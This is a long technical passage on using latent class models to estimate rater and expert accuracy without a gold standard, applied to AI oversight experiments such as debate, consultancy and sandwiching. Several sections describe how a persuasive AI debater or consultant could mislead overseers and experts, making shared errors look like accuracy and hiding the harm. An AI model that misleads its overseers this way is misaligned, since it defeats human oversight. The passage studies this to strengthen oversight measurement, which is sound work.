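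The EM algorithm often returns error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which is rarely plausible for a human rater. This is one reason Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, prefer Bayesian estimation. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes plausible values for the error rates, and updates it using the likelihood. The result is a range of plausible values for each rate instead of a single best estimate.

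The default prior in Pullin and colleagues' software works roughly as if each rater had already judged eight true claims and eight false ones and got 60% of each right. Hundreds of verdicts would outweigh this prior, but a participant in an oversight experiment may judge only a few questions. Even if we knew which claims were true, and an overseer correctly accepted eight out of eight true ones, the prior would pull the estimated sensitivity down to 80%. Pullin and colleagues also describe a hierarchical version of the model, which uses the whole group's results to help estimate the accuracy of a person with few verdicts.

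### Why "true" and "false" can swap

The agreement rates in the example above would be the same if the raters' accuracies were 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25 instead of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75. Every verdict that was right would be wrong, but the raters would still agree on the same items. In the hand calculation, this ambiguity appears as the choice between a positive and a negative square root. More generally, the likelihood doesn't change if the analyst swaps the labels "true" and "false" and adjusts the prevalence and error rates to match.

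More data of the same kind cannot show which version is correct. The analyst has to assume that raters are usually better than chance, and the 60% in Pullin and colleagues' prior is a weak form of this assumption. A single rater who is usually wrong is not a problem, because the model can detect this by comparison with the other raters and use that rater's verdicts in reverse. But Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many annotators are adversarial, the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies".

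Annotators rarely give wrong answers on purpose, but a persuasive AI could mislead honest overseers into giving them. When the consultant was wrong in the COVID-19 experiment, overseers reached the correct verdict only 37% of the time. Suppose an analyst fitted a latent class model to only those sessions, with verdicts from several overseers on each claim, and assumed that the overseers did better than chance and made independent errors. The model would classify the consultant's false positions as true and estimate the overseers' accuracy at 63%.

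### How associations between tests produce the estimates

With three tests, an analyst can calculate the estimates directly from the data. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived the formulas because they thought that even well-trained statisticians were treating the method as a black box. Let p1 be the share of patients who test positive on test 1, and p12 the share who test positive on both test 1 and test 2. If the tests were unrelated, p12 would equal p1 × p2, so their two-way association is:

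d12 = p12 − p1 × p2

The estimates for test 1 are then:

C1 = d12 × d13 / d23

sensitivity = p1 + √C1 × √((1 − π) / π)

false-positive rate = p1 − √C1 × √(π / (1 − π))

A useless test would be positive equally often in sick and healthy patients, so both estimates start from p1, test 1's overall positive rate. They move further apart as test 1's associations with the other two tests grow stronger relative to those tests' association with each other. The three-rater formula is the special case in which half the items are positive and each rater's sensitivity equals its specificity.

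Prevalence comes from the three-way association. Give each patient a score of 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one, and subtract the average score for each test. Multiply the patient's three differences together, and call the average of these products over all patients T. Then:

V = T / √(d12 × d13 × d23)

π = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − 1/(4 + V²))

When V is zero, prevalence is one half. If the tests are better than chance, a positive V means prevalence is below one half, and a negative V means it is above. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) notes that three-way statistics are hard to estimate reliably from limited data. A debate with randomly ordered answers avoids this difficulty because the experimenters already know the prevalence is one half.

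Pepe and Janes applied the formulas to three tests of hearing impairment, using results from 666 subjects. Tests 1 and 2 were both positive for 35.1% of subjects, compared with the 24.0% expected if the tests were unrelated, so d12 is 0.111. The other two associations are 0.104 and 0.092, which makes C1 equal to 0.126. V is −0.145, so the estimated prevalence is 54%, and test 1's estimated sensitivity is 84%.

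This dataset also had a gold standard, which the model did not use. The table compares the model's estimates with the values measured against the gold standard. For each test, sensitivity comes first and specificity second.

| | Latent class model | Gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 54% | 42% |
| Test 1 | 84%, 87% | 66%, 60% |
| Test 2 | 76%, 87% | 62%, 64% |
| Test 3 | 90%, 69% | 75%, 46% |

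The model overstated every test's sensitivity and specificity, in most cases by 14 percentage points or more. When all three tests were positive, it gave a 99% probability of hearing impairment, but only 63% of those subjects had it. When all three were negative, it gave a probability below 1%, but 23% had it.

The cause was dependence between the tests. Comparison with the gold standard showed that they tended to make the same mistakes, but the model attributes all association between tests to the condition, so it treated shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy. The problem could not have been detected from these data without the gold standard. With three tests, the model has as many unknowns as the data have independent frequencies, so it can fit the results perfectly even when its assumptions are false.

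In the working paper, Pepe and Janes concluded that "one cannot endorse the results of latent class analysis as being scientific". The abstract of the journal version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), is milder. In it, they still write that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails, but they allow for using the method if researchers can justify their assumptions about dependence. That justification must rest partly on a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work.

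### Campylobacter

Campylobacter, a common cause of bacterial gastroenteritis, comes closer to meeting those conditions. The bacterium is either present or absent, and laboratory tests detect it directly. The usual reference standard is culture, which means growing the bacterium from a stool sample, but exposure to air can stop its growth. Culture therefore misses some infections, although it rarely gives a false positive.

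*Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* (Asselineau, Paye and colleagues, 2018) analysed 623 samples from patients in Bordeaux and Lyon, each with results from five tests: culture, a DNA test (PCR) and three tests for the bacterium's antigens, the molecules that antibodies recognise. The researchers started the fitting from 100 different sets of values, because an algorithm that searches for the highest likelihood can stop at a lower peak.

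The standard model, which assumes conditional independence, failed the fit checks. It predicted that about 34 samples would be positive on all five tests, but 41 were. A model in which all five tests shared some errors also failed. The researchers preferred a third model, in which only the three antigen tests shared errors, because those tests detect similar molecules. It predicted that about 40 samples would be positive on all five tests and narrowly passed the overall checks, but two pairs of tests were still more strongly associated than it predicted.

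The preferred model estimated that culture detected only 82% of infections (95% confidence interval 70% to 90%). Estimated prevalence rose from 9.0% by culture alone to 10.5%, or about nine more infected patients. The results for the new tests changed more. Treating culture as the truth had understated their sensitivity and specificity, as well as the chance that a positive result was correct, which it understated by 12% to 18%. The model estimated sensitivities of 98.5% and 97.2% for the two best antigen tests, and specificities of 97.9% and 99.1%.

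No gold standard was available to confirm these figures. The researchers refit the model three times, leaving out a different antigen test each time, and the estimates barely changed. However, all five tests agreed on 90% of the samples, so most of the information about their errors came from about 60 patients. Seventeen of the 32 possible patterns of results occurred, and only 10 of those occurred in three or more patients. The usual significance tests for model fit are unreliable with so few cases per pattern, so the researchers simulated 500 datasets from each model to see how much misfit chance alone would produce.

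An oversight experiment would need a similar argument about why its raters make mistakes and what the latent class represents. A sample either contains Campylobacter or doesn't, but some questions have no clear answer, such as those that debaters in Michael and colleagues' study rated as ambiguous. A two-class model would still sort these questions into "true" and "false", possibly by which answer sounded more plausible.

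### How carefully researchers check these models

*Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014), a systematic review of 64 studies, found that use of the models had increased sharply over the previous decade, especially for infectious diseases. Most applications assumed two classes, with test results conditionally independent within each. A substantial minority of the studies reported nothing that would let readers check the model's assumptions or performance. The review concluded that readers often cannot judge whether the results are valid.

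Software is part of the difficulty. Asselineau and colleagues found that standard software offered few of the recommended checks, so running them usually required programming. In their simulations, one widely used procedure gave biased estimates for a model with shared errors, while another program fitted the same model correctly.

Medical researchers still use the method with only three tests. *Molecular, parasitological and clinical diagnosis of female genital schistosomiasis* uses a two-class model to compare a DNA test on genital swabs, urine microscopy and visual examination of the cervix in women in Cameroon. The study describes the approach as allowing unbiased estimates, which is correct only if the model's assumptions hold, and results from three tests alone cannot show whether they do. The three methods detect different signs of infection, so they are less likely to share errors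 than three antigen tests, but it is also less certain that they all measure the same condition.

### Applications to oversight data

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a latent class model to verdicts from debate, consultancy or sandwiching experiments. Researchers instead score overseers against a fixed answer key. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) describes its design as a simplified form of sandwiching that replaces the experts with ground-truth labels. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats each language-model judge as a binary classifier and compares its verdicts with the actual correctness of the proposed answers. A latent class model would add little on that study's programming problems, because their solutions can be tested by running them, but it would be more useful where the answer key depends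 on fallible experts.

Some experiments have found that raters vary in the way Dawid and Skene's model is meant to describe. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the top two judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, well above the average. Khan and colleagues calculated the accuracy of each of their 21 human judges and found that it varied more in consultancy than in debate, mainly because judges differed in how well they resisted a consultant who was wrong. However, they had chosen these judges partly for their agreement with one another. If some of that agreement came from shared mistakes, a latent class model would overestimate the judges' accuracy.

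The closest published application comes from a competition in which AI systems debated a simulated user. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026) analysed 4,000 responses from eight systems. Language-model judges had rated each response on four standards of good conversation, namely whether it was sufficiently informative, truthful, relevant and clear. The statistical problem was similar to that of scoring oversight, although the study did not test oversight itself, because the judges rated the quality of responses rather than deciding which side of a debate was right. The competition's official human annotations provided an outside check.

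Miyaguchi and Johnston fitted a model that estimated each judge's accuracy from the pattern of votes, without using the official annotations. With only the six most capable judges, the model ranked the eight debating systems in the same order as a simple average of the judges' scores. The estimated accuracies also poorly predicted how well judges matched the official annotations. For informativeness, the rank correlation between the judges' estimated and official scores was 0.37, even though the official scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. Allowing for shared errors between related judges raised the correlation only to 0.41.

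Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the official annotations rather than from the model. But one of the published exchanges shows how agreement among judges can mislead. The user held that the Earth is round, and the system, which was supposed to argue against the user, gave further evidence that it is round. The official annotators marked the response as failing all four standards, while all six judges marked it as meeting all four. A latent class model that assumed independent errors would treat those six matching votes as strong evidence that the response was good.

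## Are one or two expert labels per question enough?

Most oversight experiments have one expert label per question. One or two labels are enough only if the raters' error rates are identifiable and the experiment has enough questions. Error rates are identifiable if unlimited data of the same kind would determine them uniquely.

### Counting the unknowns

For true-or-false claims, a model with R raters has 2R + 1 unknowns: each rater's sensitivity and specificity, plus the prevalence. The data are the frequencies of each pattern of verdicts. Two raters can produce four patterns (both accept, only the first accepts, only the second accepts, both reject), but the four frequencies must add up to 1, so only three are free to vary. In general, R raters give 2^R − 1 free frequencies.

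A debate between two answers in random order has fewer unknowns, because prevalence is one half and each rater has a single accuracy. It also has fewer free frequencies, 2^(R−1) − 1 for R raters. The random order makes "both chose A" as common as "both chose B", so the only information is which raters agreed.

| Raters per question | True-or-false claims: unknowns | Free frequencies | Debates in random order: unknowns | Free frequencies |
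|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 | 5 | 15 |

Two raters are too few in both cases, and three are just enough. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, recommend three to five. A fourth rater provides more frequencies than the model needs, and an analyst can use the extra ones to check whether the model fits.

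### One expert and one overseer

In the debate example from the previous section, the expert and the overseer agreed on 74% of questions. Many pairs of accuracies would produce that rate if the two raters' errors were independent:

| Expert's accuracy | Overseer's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 74% |
| 90% | 80% | 74% |
| 85% | 84% | 74% |
| 80% | 90% | 74% |
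| 74% | 100% | 74% |

No number of extra questions would help an analyst choose between these rows. If both raters are better than chance, though, the data do rule out an accuracy below 74% for either one. Experimenters who score the overseer against the expert's labels are assuming that the expert makes no mistakes, which amounts to choosing the first row.

### Adding a second expert or more overseers

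With a second expert label on every question, the two experts and the overseer have three pairwise agreement rates, which the three-rater formula can use to estimate their three accuracies. If the two experts are equally accurate, their accuracy can be estimated without the overseer. For example, 82% agreement between them implies that each is right 90% of the time. Both calculations assume that the experts make independent mistakes, which may not be true if they trained on the same textbooks.

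A second overseer can replace a second expert label at lower cost. Suppose two overseers, drawn at random from the same pool, judge each question alongside one expert. The two unknowns are the overseers' average accuracy and the expert's accuracy, and two agreement rates are enough to solve for them. If the overseers agree with each other on 68% of questions, their average accuracy is 80%. If an overseer agrees with the expert on 74% of questions on average, the expert's accuracy is 90%. One expert label per question is therefore enough in principle, if the overseers' errors are independent of one another's and of the expert's.

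The 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues looks well suited to this approach because the four participants in its analysis and the answer key make five raters for the same questions. With four options per question, a full Dawid and Skene model has 63 unknowns (12 for each rater and three for how often each option is correct). Five raters can produce 1,024 patterns of answers, far more than the model needs, but 100 questions can show at most 100 of them. A simpler model gives each rater one accuracy and assumes wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options.

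The published scores suggest that even the simpler model would fail. If four people with the participants' average assisted accuracy had made independent mistakes, a simple vote among them would have been right about 92% of the time on MMLU and 93% on QuALITY. The experiment's confidence-weighted votes were right only 78.0% and 86.0% of the time. A faulty answer key could explain the MMLU result only if more than a fifth of the key's answers were wrong. More likely, participants often made the same mistakes, either because some questions were harder or because they were all using the same assistant.

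### Two groups with different prevalence

Medical researchers who have only two tests often use the design in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980). They apply both tests in two populations with different prevalences and assume that each test's error rates are the same in both. Each population provides three free frequencies, which gives six frequencies to estimate six unknowns (two error rates for each test and one prevalence for each population). If the error rates could differ between populations, every new population would add five unknowns but only three frequencies, so adding populations would never help.

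Hui and Walter's example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The data came from 555 people in a US school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium:

| | Mantoux positive | Tine positive | Both positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| School district | 3.2% | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Sanatorium | 69.4% | 69.9% | 67.1% |

Each row is a mixture of results from infected and uninfected people, so changing the prevalence moves its three numbers along a straight line. Two populations are enough to determine that line. At each end, everyone has the same disease status, so if the tests are independent, the share of people positive on both equals the product of the two separate positive rates.

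Below the school district on the line, this happens at positive rates of 0.7% and 1.6%, which are the two tests' false-positive rates. Above the sanatorium, it happens at 96.6% and 96.9%, which are their sensitivities. The estimated prevalence is 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. Hui and Walter checked the sensitivities against results from 362 patients with culture-proven tuberculosis. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of them and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the model's estimates of 3.4% and 3.1%.

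This design doesn't help when a debate's answers are randomly ordered, because the correct answer then comes first half the time in every set of questions. If accuracies are the same in two sets, the expected agreement rate is also the same, so the second set adds no information. If accuracies differ, the second set adds one agreement rate but two unknown accuracies.

In consultancy, the experimenters could make the prevalences differ by assigning consultants to the correct side 80% of the time in one set and 20% in the other. But they need the answer key to know which side is correct. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of questions and each set has 100 consultancies. In the first set, 77 consultants are actually right and the key marks 76 of them as right, so its sensitivity is 99%. In the second set, 23 are actually right and the key marks 19 of them as right, so its sensitivity is 83%. The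 assignment changes the key's error rates along with the prevalence, which violates the method's assumption that those error rates are the same in both sets.

A more natural difference in prevalence would come from two AI models that are right at different rates. Suppose 80% of one model's claims are true and 50% of the other's. An expert with 90% sensitivity and specificity checks both sets, and so does an overseer. If the overseer's sensitivity and specificity are 80% on both sets, the Hui-Walter method recovers all the true values. But if they are 80% on the first model's claims and 70% on the second's, even an unlimited sample gives wrong answers:

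| | True value | Hui-Walter estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's sensitivity | 90% | 96% |
| Expert's specificity | 90% | 73% |
| Overseer's sensitivity | 80% and 70% | 84% |
| Overseer's specificity | 80% and 70% | 68% |
| True claims, first model | 80% | 69% |
| True claims, second model | 50% | 34% |

All the estimates are plausible, and the model fits perfectly because it has six unknowns for six frequencies, so the analyst would see no sign of a problem. A third set of claims would add three frequencies and only one unknown, so the analyst could check the fit.

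Veterinary researchers use knowledge of the animals and the laboratory to defend the assumption that a test's error rates are the same in each group. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, a study of Brucella infection in Tanzanian livestock, compared herds from pastoralist and other communities. It defended the assumption on the grounds that the animals were mostly of similar breeds and every sample was tested with the same protocols and reagents. *Large-scale evaluation of bacteriological-based method and qPCR performance for Brucellosis diagnosis* divided slaughtered cattle and buffaloes into four groups by species and earlier blood-test result, because the researchers expected prevalence to differ between them. Oversight experimenters can keep the instructions and the overseers the same, but they would also have to show that the false claims in each set are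 equally hard to spot.

### Why a matching count is not enough

If the data have fewer free frequencies than the model has unknowns, some unknowns cannot be determined without further information. Having at least as many frequencies as unknowns does not guarantee that the model is identifiable, meaning that the unknowns have a unique answer, because some frequencies may carry no new information. Many researchers believe that it does, although Goodman showed otherwise in 1974, as Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010) point out in *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing*.

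This can happen in the Hui-Walter design. If the two populations have the same prevalence, there are still six unknowns and six frequencies, but the second population's three frequencies repeat the first's. The two points that should fix the line coincide, and infinitely many solutions fit. If the prevalences are close but not equal, a small sampling error can change the line's direction. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, warn that the method can perform very poorly when prevalences are similar.

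Three raters can also be too few. Suppose a debate has an expert, an overseer and a third rater who guesses at random. There are three agreement rates from which to estimate three accuracies, but the guesser agrees with each of the others half the time, however accurate they are. The formula for the expert's accuracy becomes zero divided by zero. The analyst learns that the third rater is guessing, but has only the 74% agreement rate between the expert and the overseer from which to estimate both of their accuracies.

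Small samples can make estimates unstable even when the data provide more free frequencies than the model has unknowns. Hemati, Meletis and colleagues (2022), in *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, applied four tests for a chronic gut infection to 54 goats and 73 sheep. For each species, they had 15 free frequencies and 13 unknowns, including four for shared errors, but several patterns of test results never occurred. With priors that treated every possible value as equally likely, the estimates were unstable, so the researchers did not report them.

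They then used prior distributions that put each test's specificity at about 95% or 98%. The resulting estimates were stable but still imprecise. In sheep, the new test's estimated sensitivity was 68%, with a 95% interval from 43% to 95%. The experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues were of a similar size, with 47 questions and 121 claims respectively.

### How much 100 questions can show

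With 100 questions, an agreement rate of 0.65 has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 100), or about 0.05. The three-rater formula uses c = 2 × agreement − 1, which doubles the standard error, so an estimate of c = 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.10. The true value of c could easily be 0.20 or 0.40.

The other two agreement rates are uncertain too, and the errors in all three are correlated because the rates come from the same questions. The table gives approximate standard errors that account for this, in percentage points, for the three raters in the worked example. The last column gives the standard error for the overseer's accuracy if the experimenter had a perfect answer key.

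| Questions | Expert (90%) | Overseer (80%) | Language-model judge (75%) | Overseer, perfect key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 9.4 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| 400 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. With 100 questions, the expert's interval would run from 77% to above 100%. Narrowing the overseer's interval to five percentage points on either side would take about 520 questions.

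Comparisons between protocols are even less precise. If two protocols are each tested on their own 100 questions, the difference between their overseers' accuracies has a standard error of about eight points, so only a gap of about 16 points or more would be distinguishable from chance. The 10-point gap between human debate and human consultancy in Michael and colleagues' experiment was barely significant even with a fixed answer key.

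Estimating sensitivity and specificity separately takes more data, especially when one kind of case is rare. Walter and Irwig analysed chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers, which three radiologists had checked for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The radiologists missed an estimated 24%, 36% and 25% of true cases, with standard errors of 11, 17 and 12 percentage points. Only an estimated 5% or so of the men had the condition, so these figures rest on about 90 true cases. The false-positive rates, which come from the other 1,600 men, had standard errors of half a point or less. An overseer's specificity is similarly hard to estimate when the AI is rarely wrong.

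Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph (2010), in *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies*, calculated how many patients researchers need to estimate a new test's sensitivity with a 95% interval averaging 10 percentage points wide. When the prevalence was unknown and the only other test had sensitivity and specificity somewhere between 60% and 80%, even 100,000 patients, the largest sample they tried, were not enough. Adding a third, more accurate test with independent errors reduced the requirement to 2,120 patients. When the prevalence was known to be around 70%, the requirement was 440 patients with two tests and 416 with three.

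The advice to choose subjects whose prevalence is well known is easy to follow in an oversight experiment. In a consultancy with two possible answers, random assignment fixes prevalence at one half, even if the answer key contains mistakes. Fixing prevalence this way rules out the Hui-Walter design, but it also removes one of the largest sources of uncertainty.

### Prior knowledge of expert accuracy

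An analyst who cannot add raters can use prior distributions to add outside information. Dendukuri and colleagues note that with only one or two tests, at least two of the unknowns need informative priors. A debate in random order gives only one frequency too few to estimate all the unknowns, so a prior on the expert's accuracy is enough.

The estimate of the overseer's accuracy can't be much more precise than the prior on the expert's accuracy. If the expert and the overseer agree on 74% of questions and the expert's accuracy is somewhere between 85% and 95%, the overseer's accuracy is between 77% and 84%. More questions would make the 74% more precise but would not narrow that range.

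Dendukuri and colleagues describe a medical example of the same limit, in a plan to estimate how common the parasite Strongyloides was among refugees. Earlier research had left an interval about 40 percentage points wide. With two imperfect tests, a finite sample could narrow the interval to 30 points, but even an infinite sample could not narrow it to 10. Adding a third test of moderate accuracy would make 10 points achievable with 5,660 people.

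Priors also need evidence behind them. Lewis and Torgerson stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population being tested and that an arbitrary guess may strongly influence the results. A doctor's score on a licensing exam would therefore be weak evidence of how well the same doctor judges medical advice written by an AI. But treating the expert as perfect, the usual alternative, is a stronger assumption than any reasonable prior. Dendukuri and colleagues cite Gustafson's finding that models with more unknowns than the data can determine, when given a little prior information, often outperform simpler, identifiable models.

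### Spreading raters over pairs

The three-rater formula uses only agreement between pairs, so each question needs labels from only two of the three raters. The expert and the overseer could label one set of questions, the expert and a language-model judge could label a second, and the overseer and the judge could label a third. Each rater's accuracy must be the same in every set, which experimenters can ensure, on average, by assigning questions to the sets at random from a single pool. A Hui-Walter design can't use this random assignment because its sets have to differ.

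Ibrahim and colleagues extended this idea to questions with more than two options. They show that analysts can estimate a full table of error rates for each rater from pairs of raters, as long as the rater shares questions with several others and each option has at least one rater who rarely chooses it wrongly. Analysts don't need to know who these raters are, so the researchers suggest having every pair of raters share some questions. For a given precision, estimating from triples requires more shared labels as the number of options grows, while estimating from pairs does not.

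Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, call some of the earlier conditions restrictive. The main method needed two separate groups of raters, each with a specialist for every option. Their version needs only one such group, and it can also fill in missing pairs. Suppose an expert and an overseer never judged the same question. The experimenters ask two designated raters, L and R, to share questions with each other, and also have R share questions with the expert and L with the overseer. With two answers in random order, the missing value is:

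c(expert, overseer) = c(expert, R) × c(overseer, L) / c(L, R)

Judges in existing experiments share too few questions for an analyst to estimate each judge's accuracy separately. Khan and colleagues' 21 judges form 210 pairs. If their verdicts were spread evenly over the 47 questions and four protocols, each pair would have shared only about two questions per protocol. An analyst would have to treat the judges as interchangeable and estimate one average accuracy for each protocol.

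### Labelling some questions twice

A second expert could label only a random sample of the questions. If the two experts are equally accurate, the analyst can calculate their accuracy from how often they agree on that sample, then use it to correct the overseer's score on all the questions. The second label has to come from a different person. Walter and Irwig count a repeat classification by the same method as a separate observation, but their model requires the errors in the two classifications to be independent, and an expert who holds a mistaken belief is likely to give the same wrong answer twice.

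The table compares these designs for debates in random order, using the same accuracies as before and assuming independent errors. The last two columns are approximate standard errors in percentage points.

| Design | Expert labels | Expert's accuracy | Overseer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, overseer and language-model judge on the same 100 questions | 100 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| The same, plus 900 questions for the overseer and judge only | 100 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
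| Three rotating pairs with 100 questions each | 200 | 8.6 | 6.5 |
| One expert and two interchangeable overseers on the same 100 questions | 100 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| One expert and one overseer on 200 questions, with a second expert on 50 of them | 250 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

Rotating pairs use twice as many expert labels as the first design and still give less precise estimates, so they make sense mainly when raters can't all judge the same questions. Adding a second expert gives the best estimate of expert accuracy but takes the most expert time. Collecting a second overseer's verdict on each question is the cheapest way to measure the overseer more precisely, but this design is also the most vulnerable to shared mistakes, because both overseers judge the same question after reading the same AI-written arguments.

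## What if experts and overseers read the same AI arguments?

An expert and an overseer who read the same AI arguments can make the same mistake without ever speaking to each other. Suppose an AI debater defends the wrong answer to a question about a story by quoting the story out of context. An overseer who doesn't notice the missing context will pick the wrong answer. The expert is harder to fool, but if the expert does go wrong, it will probably be on this question too. Their errors are then conditionally dependent, because even once we know the true answer, a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other more likely.

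The three-rater formula assumes that this doesn't happen. In the running example, the expert is right 90% of the time, the overseer 80% and the language-model judge 75%. With independent errors, the expert and the overseer agree on 74% of questions and are both wrong on 2%. Now suppose they read the same debate, while the judge answers without it. If each rater's accuracy stays the same but the expert and the overseer are both wrong on 4.5% of questions, they must also both be right on an extra 2.5%, and their agreement rises to 79%. The formula then gives these estimates:

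| | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Overseer | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Language-model judge | 75% | 75% | 73% |

As with the hearing tests, the mistakes shared by the expert and the overseer are counted as accuracy, which raises the estimates for both. The estimate for the judge falls, although the judge is the only rater whose errors are independent of the others'.

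Correcting for a known error rate does worse. If the analyst knows the expert is wrong on 10% of questions and applies the one-line correction for debates, the overseer's estimated accuracy is 86%. Scoring the overseer directly against the expert's labels gives 79%, which is nearly right only because mistakes only the expert makes lower the score about as much as shared mistakes raise it. If the overseer made every mistake the expert made, the direct score would be 90%.

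Having experts and overseers read the same arguments can also hide the harm done by a misleading AI. Suppose a more persuasive debater misleads both the expert and the overseer on 5% of all questions, and both would otherwise have answered those questions correctly. The overseer's true accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and the expert's from 90% to 85%. But they still agree on 74% of questions, so the overseer's score against the expert's labels doesn't change. The three-rater formula hardly helps, because its estimate of the overseer's accuracy falls by only about one point, to 79%.

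### When the verdict under test feeds the answer key

Incorporation bias is a different problem, in which the index test's result helps determine the reference standard. Handels, Wolfs and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, give the example of a biomarker for Alzheimer's disease. If a panel sees a patient's biomarker result before making a diagnosis, the diagnosis will tend to match the biomarker, which will then look more accurate than it is. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, therefore say that researchers must hide the index result from the panel.

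Handels and colleagues use a separate term, diagnostic review bias, for cases where experts know the index result while making the diagnosis but don't formally use it. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice because people can't easily tell how much a known result has influenced them.

Incorporation bias, where the expert's answer depends partly on the overseer's verdict, can produce almost the same data as shared arguments. If the expert and the overseer read nothing in common, but the expert adopts the overseer's verdict on one question in five, they agree on 79% of questions, as they did after reading the same debate. Hiding the verdict from the expert would prevent incorporation bias, but it wouldn't stop a misleading argument from influencing both of them if both had read it.

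The original sandwiching plan is exposed to both problems. In the final review, Bowman and colleagues have the experts compare the model with one trained under the experts' own supervision. This review begins only once the non-experts are satisfied, so the experts know that the overseers have approved the output. If the output includes the reasons that convinced the overseers, the experts also read the same arguments.

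When experts can see an AI's suggestions while labeling questions, the type of bias depends on what the study scores. If it scores the AI, the result is incorporation bias, because the AI's answers helped make the answer key. If it scores an overseer who consulted the same AI, the suggestions are a shared source of error for the overseer and the experts.

### How readily people follow AI suggestions

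Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of suggestions by making answer keys for the same texts with and without them. They hired 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York, with 20 possible themes. A theme entered the key if at least three of five workers chose it.

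The workers' answer key included 40% of GPT-4's proposed labels when they worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could see GPT-4's proposals, depending on how the interface displayed them. GPT-4's labels did not change, but its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 to 0.79. The score of a second model, Llama, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 against a key made with its own suggestions.

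The workers also agreed with one another more when the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance. All five chose the same 38% of those labels, compared with 8% when they worked unaided. The themes were open to interpretation and nobody had a definitive set of labels, so some of the suggestions the workers adopted may have been right. Schroeder and colleagues also note that specialists might follow suggestions less.

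*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with objectively correct answers. Its 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as the work of an AI and had planted several kinds of error in them. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

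A debater defending a wrong answer would use something more like a misapplied rule than a mistyped digit. If two reviewers each have a 69% chance of missing a misapplied rule, and they err independently, both will miss it almost half the time. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate the quality of labels when annotators have seen the same suggestions. However, every participant in their experiment saw suggestions, so it can't show how many would have made the same mistakes without them. Some tables may have been hard to read, and difficult questions can also cause shared errors.

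Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested more qualified reviewers in *EduPanel*. EduPanel is a language-model judge that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience rated 12 videos on ten aspects of quality, from 1 to 5. They first rated every video alone, then saw EduPanel's scores and explanations and could revise their ratings. The researchers had replaced some of EduPanel's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the originals. They warned the experts that EduPanel could be wrong, but didn't mention the planted errors.

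Across the 26 planted errors in the analysis, the experts disagreed with the false score 44% of the time. They also disagreed with 10% of the scores that EduPanel had got right. Detection rose from 29% for two-point errors to 55% for four-point errors. But the experts revised only 17% of their own ratings when EduPanel's score was correct and 21% when it was planted.

Agreement among the experts still increased in the second round. Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Practice may explain part of this increase, but its effect can't be measured because no comparison group rated the videos twice without the AI.

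The experts in this study recorded their own ratings before they saw the AI's, whereas Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers saw the AI's suggestions first and mostly followed them. This contrast suggests that people are harder to sway once they have recorded their own judgement, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that the order was the cause.

EduPanel's evaluation shows what can happen when AI commentary influences the key. One researcher decided the final scores after reading the experts' ratings and commentary from EduPanel running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The team also calculated a consensus from the experts' first ratings alone, and tested a version of EduPanel running on a GPT model. The table shows each version's average error, in points on the five-point scale.

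| Model behind EduPanel | Error against the researcher's key | Error against the experts' first ratings |
|---|---|---|
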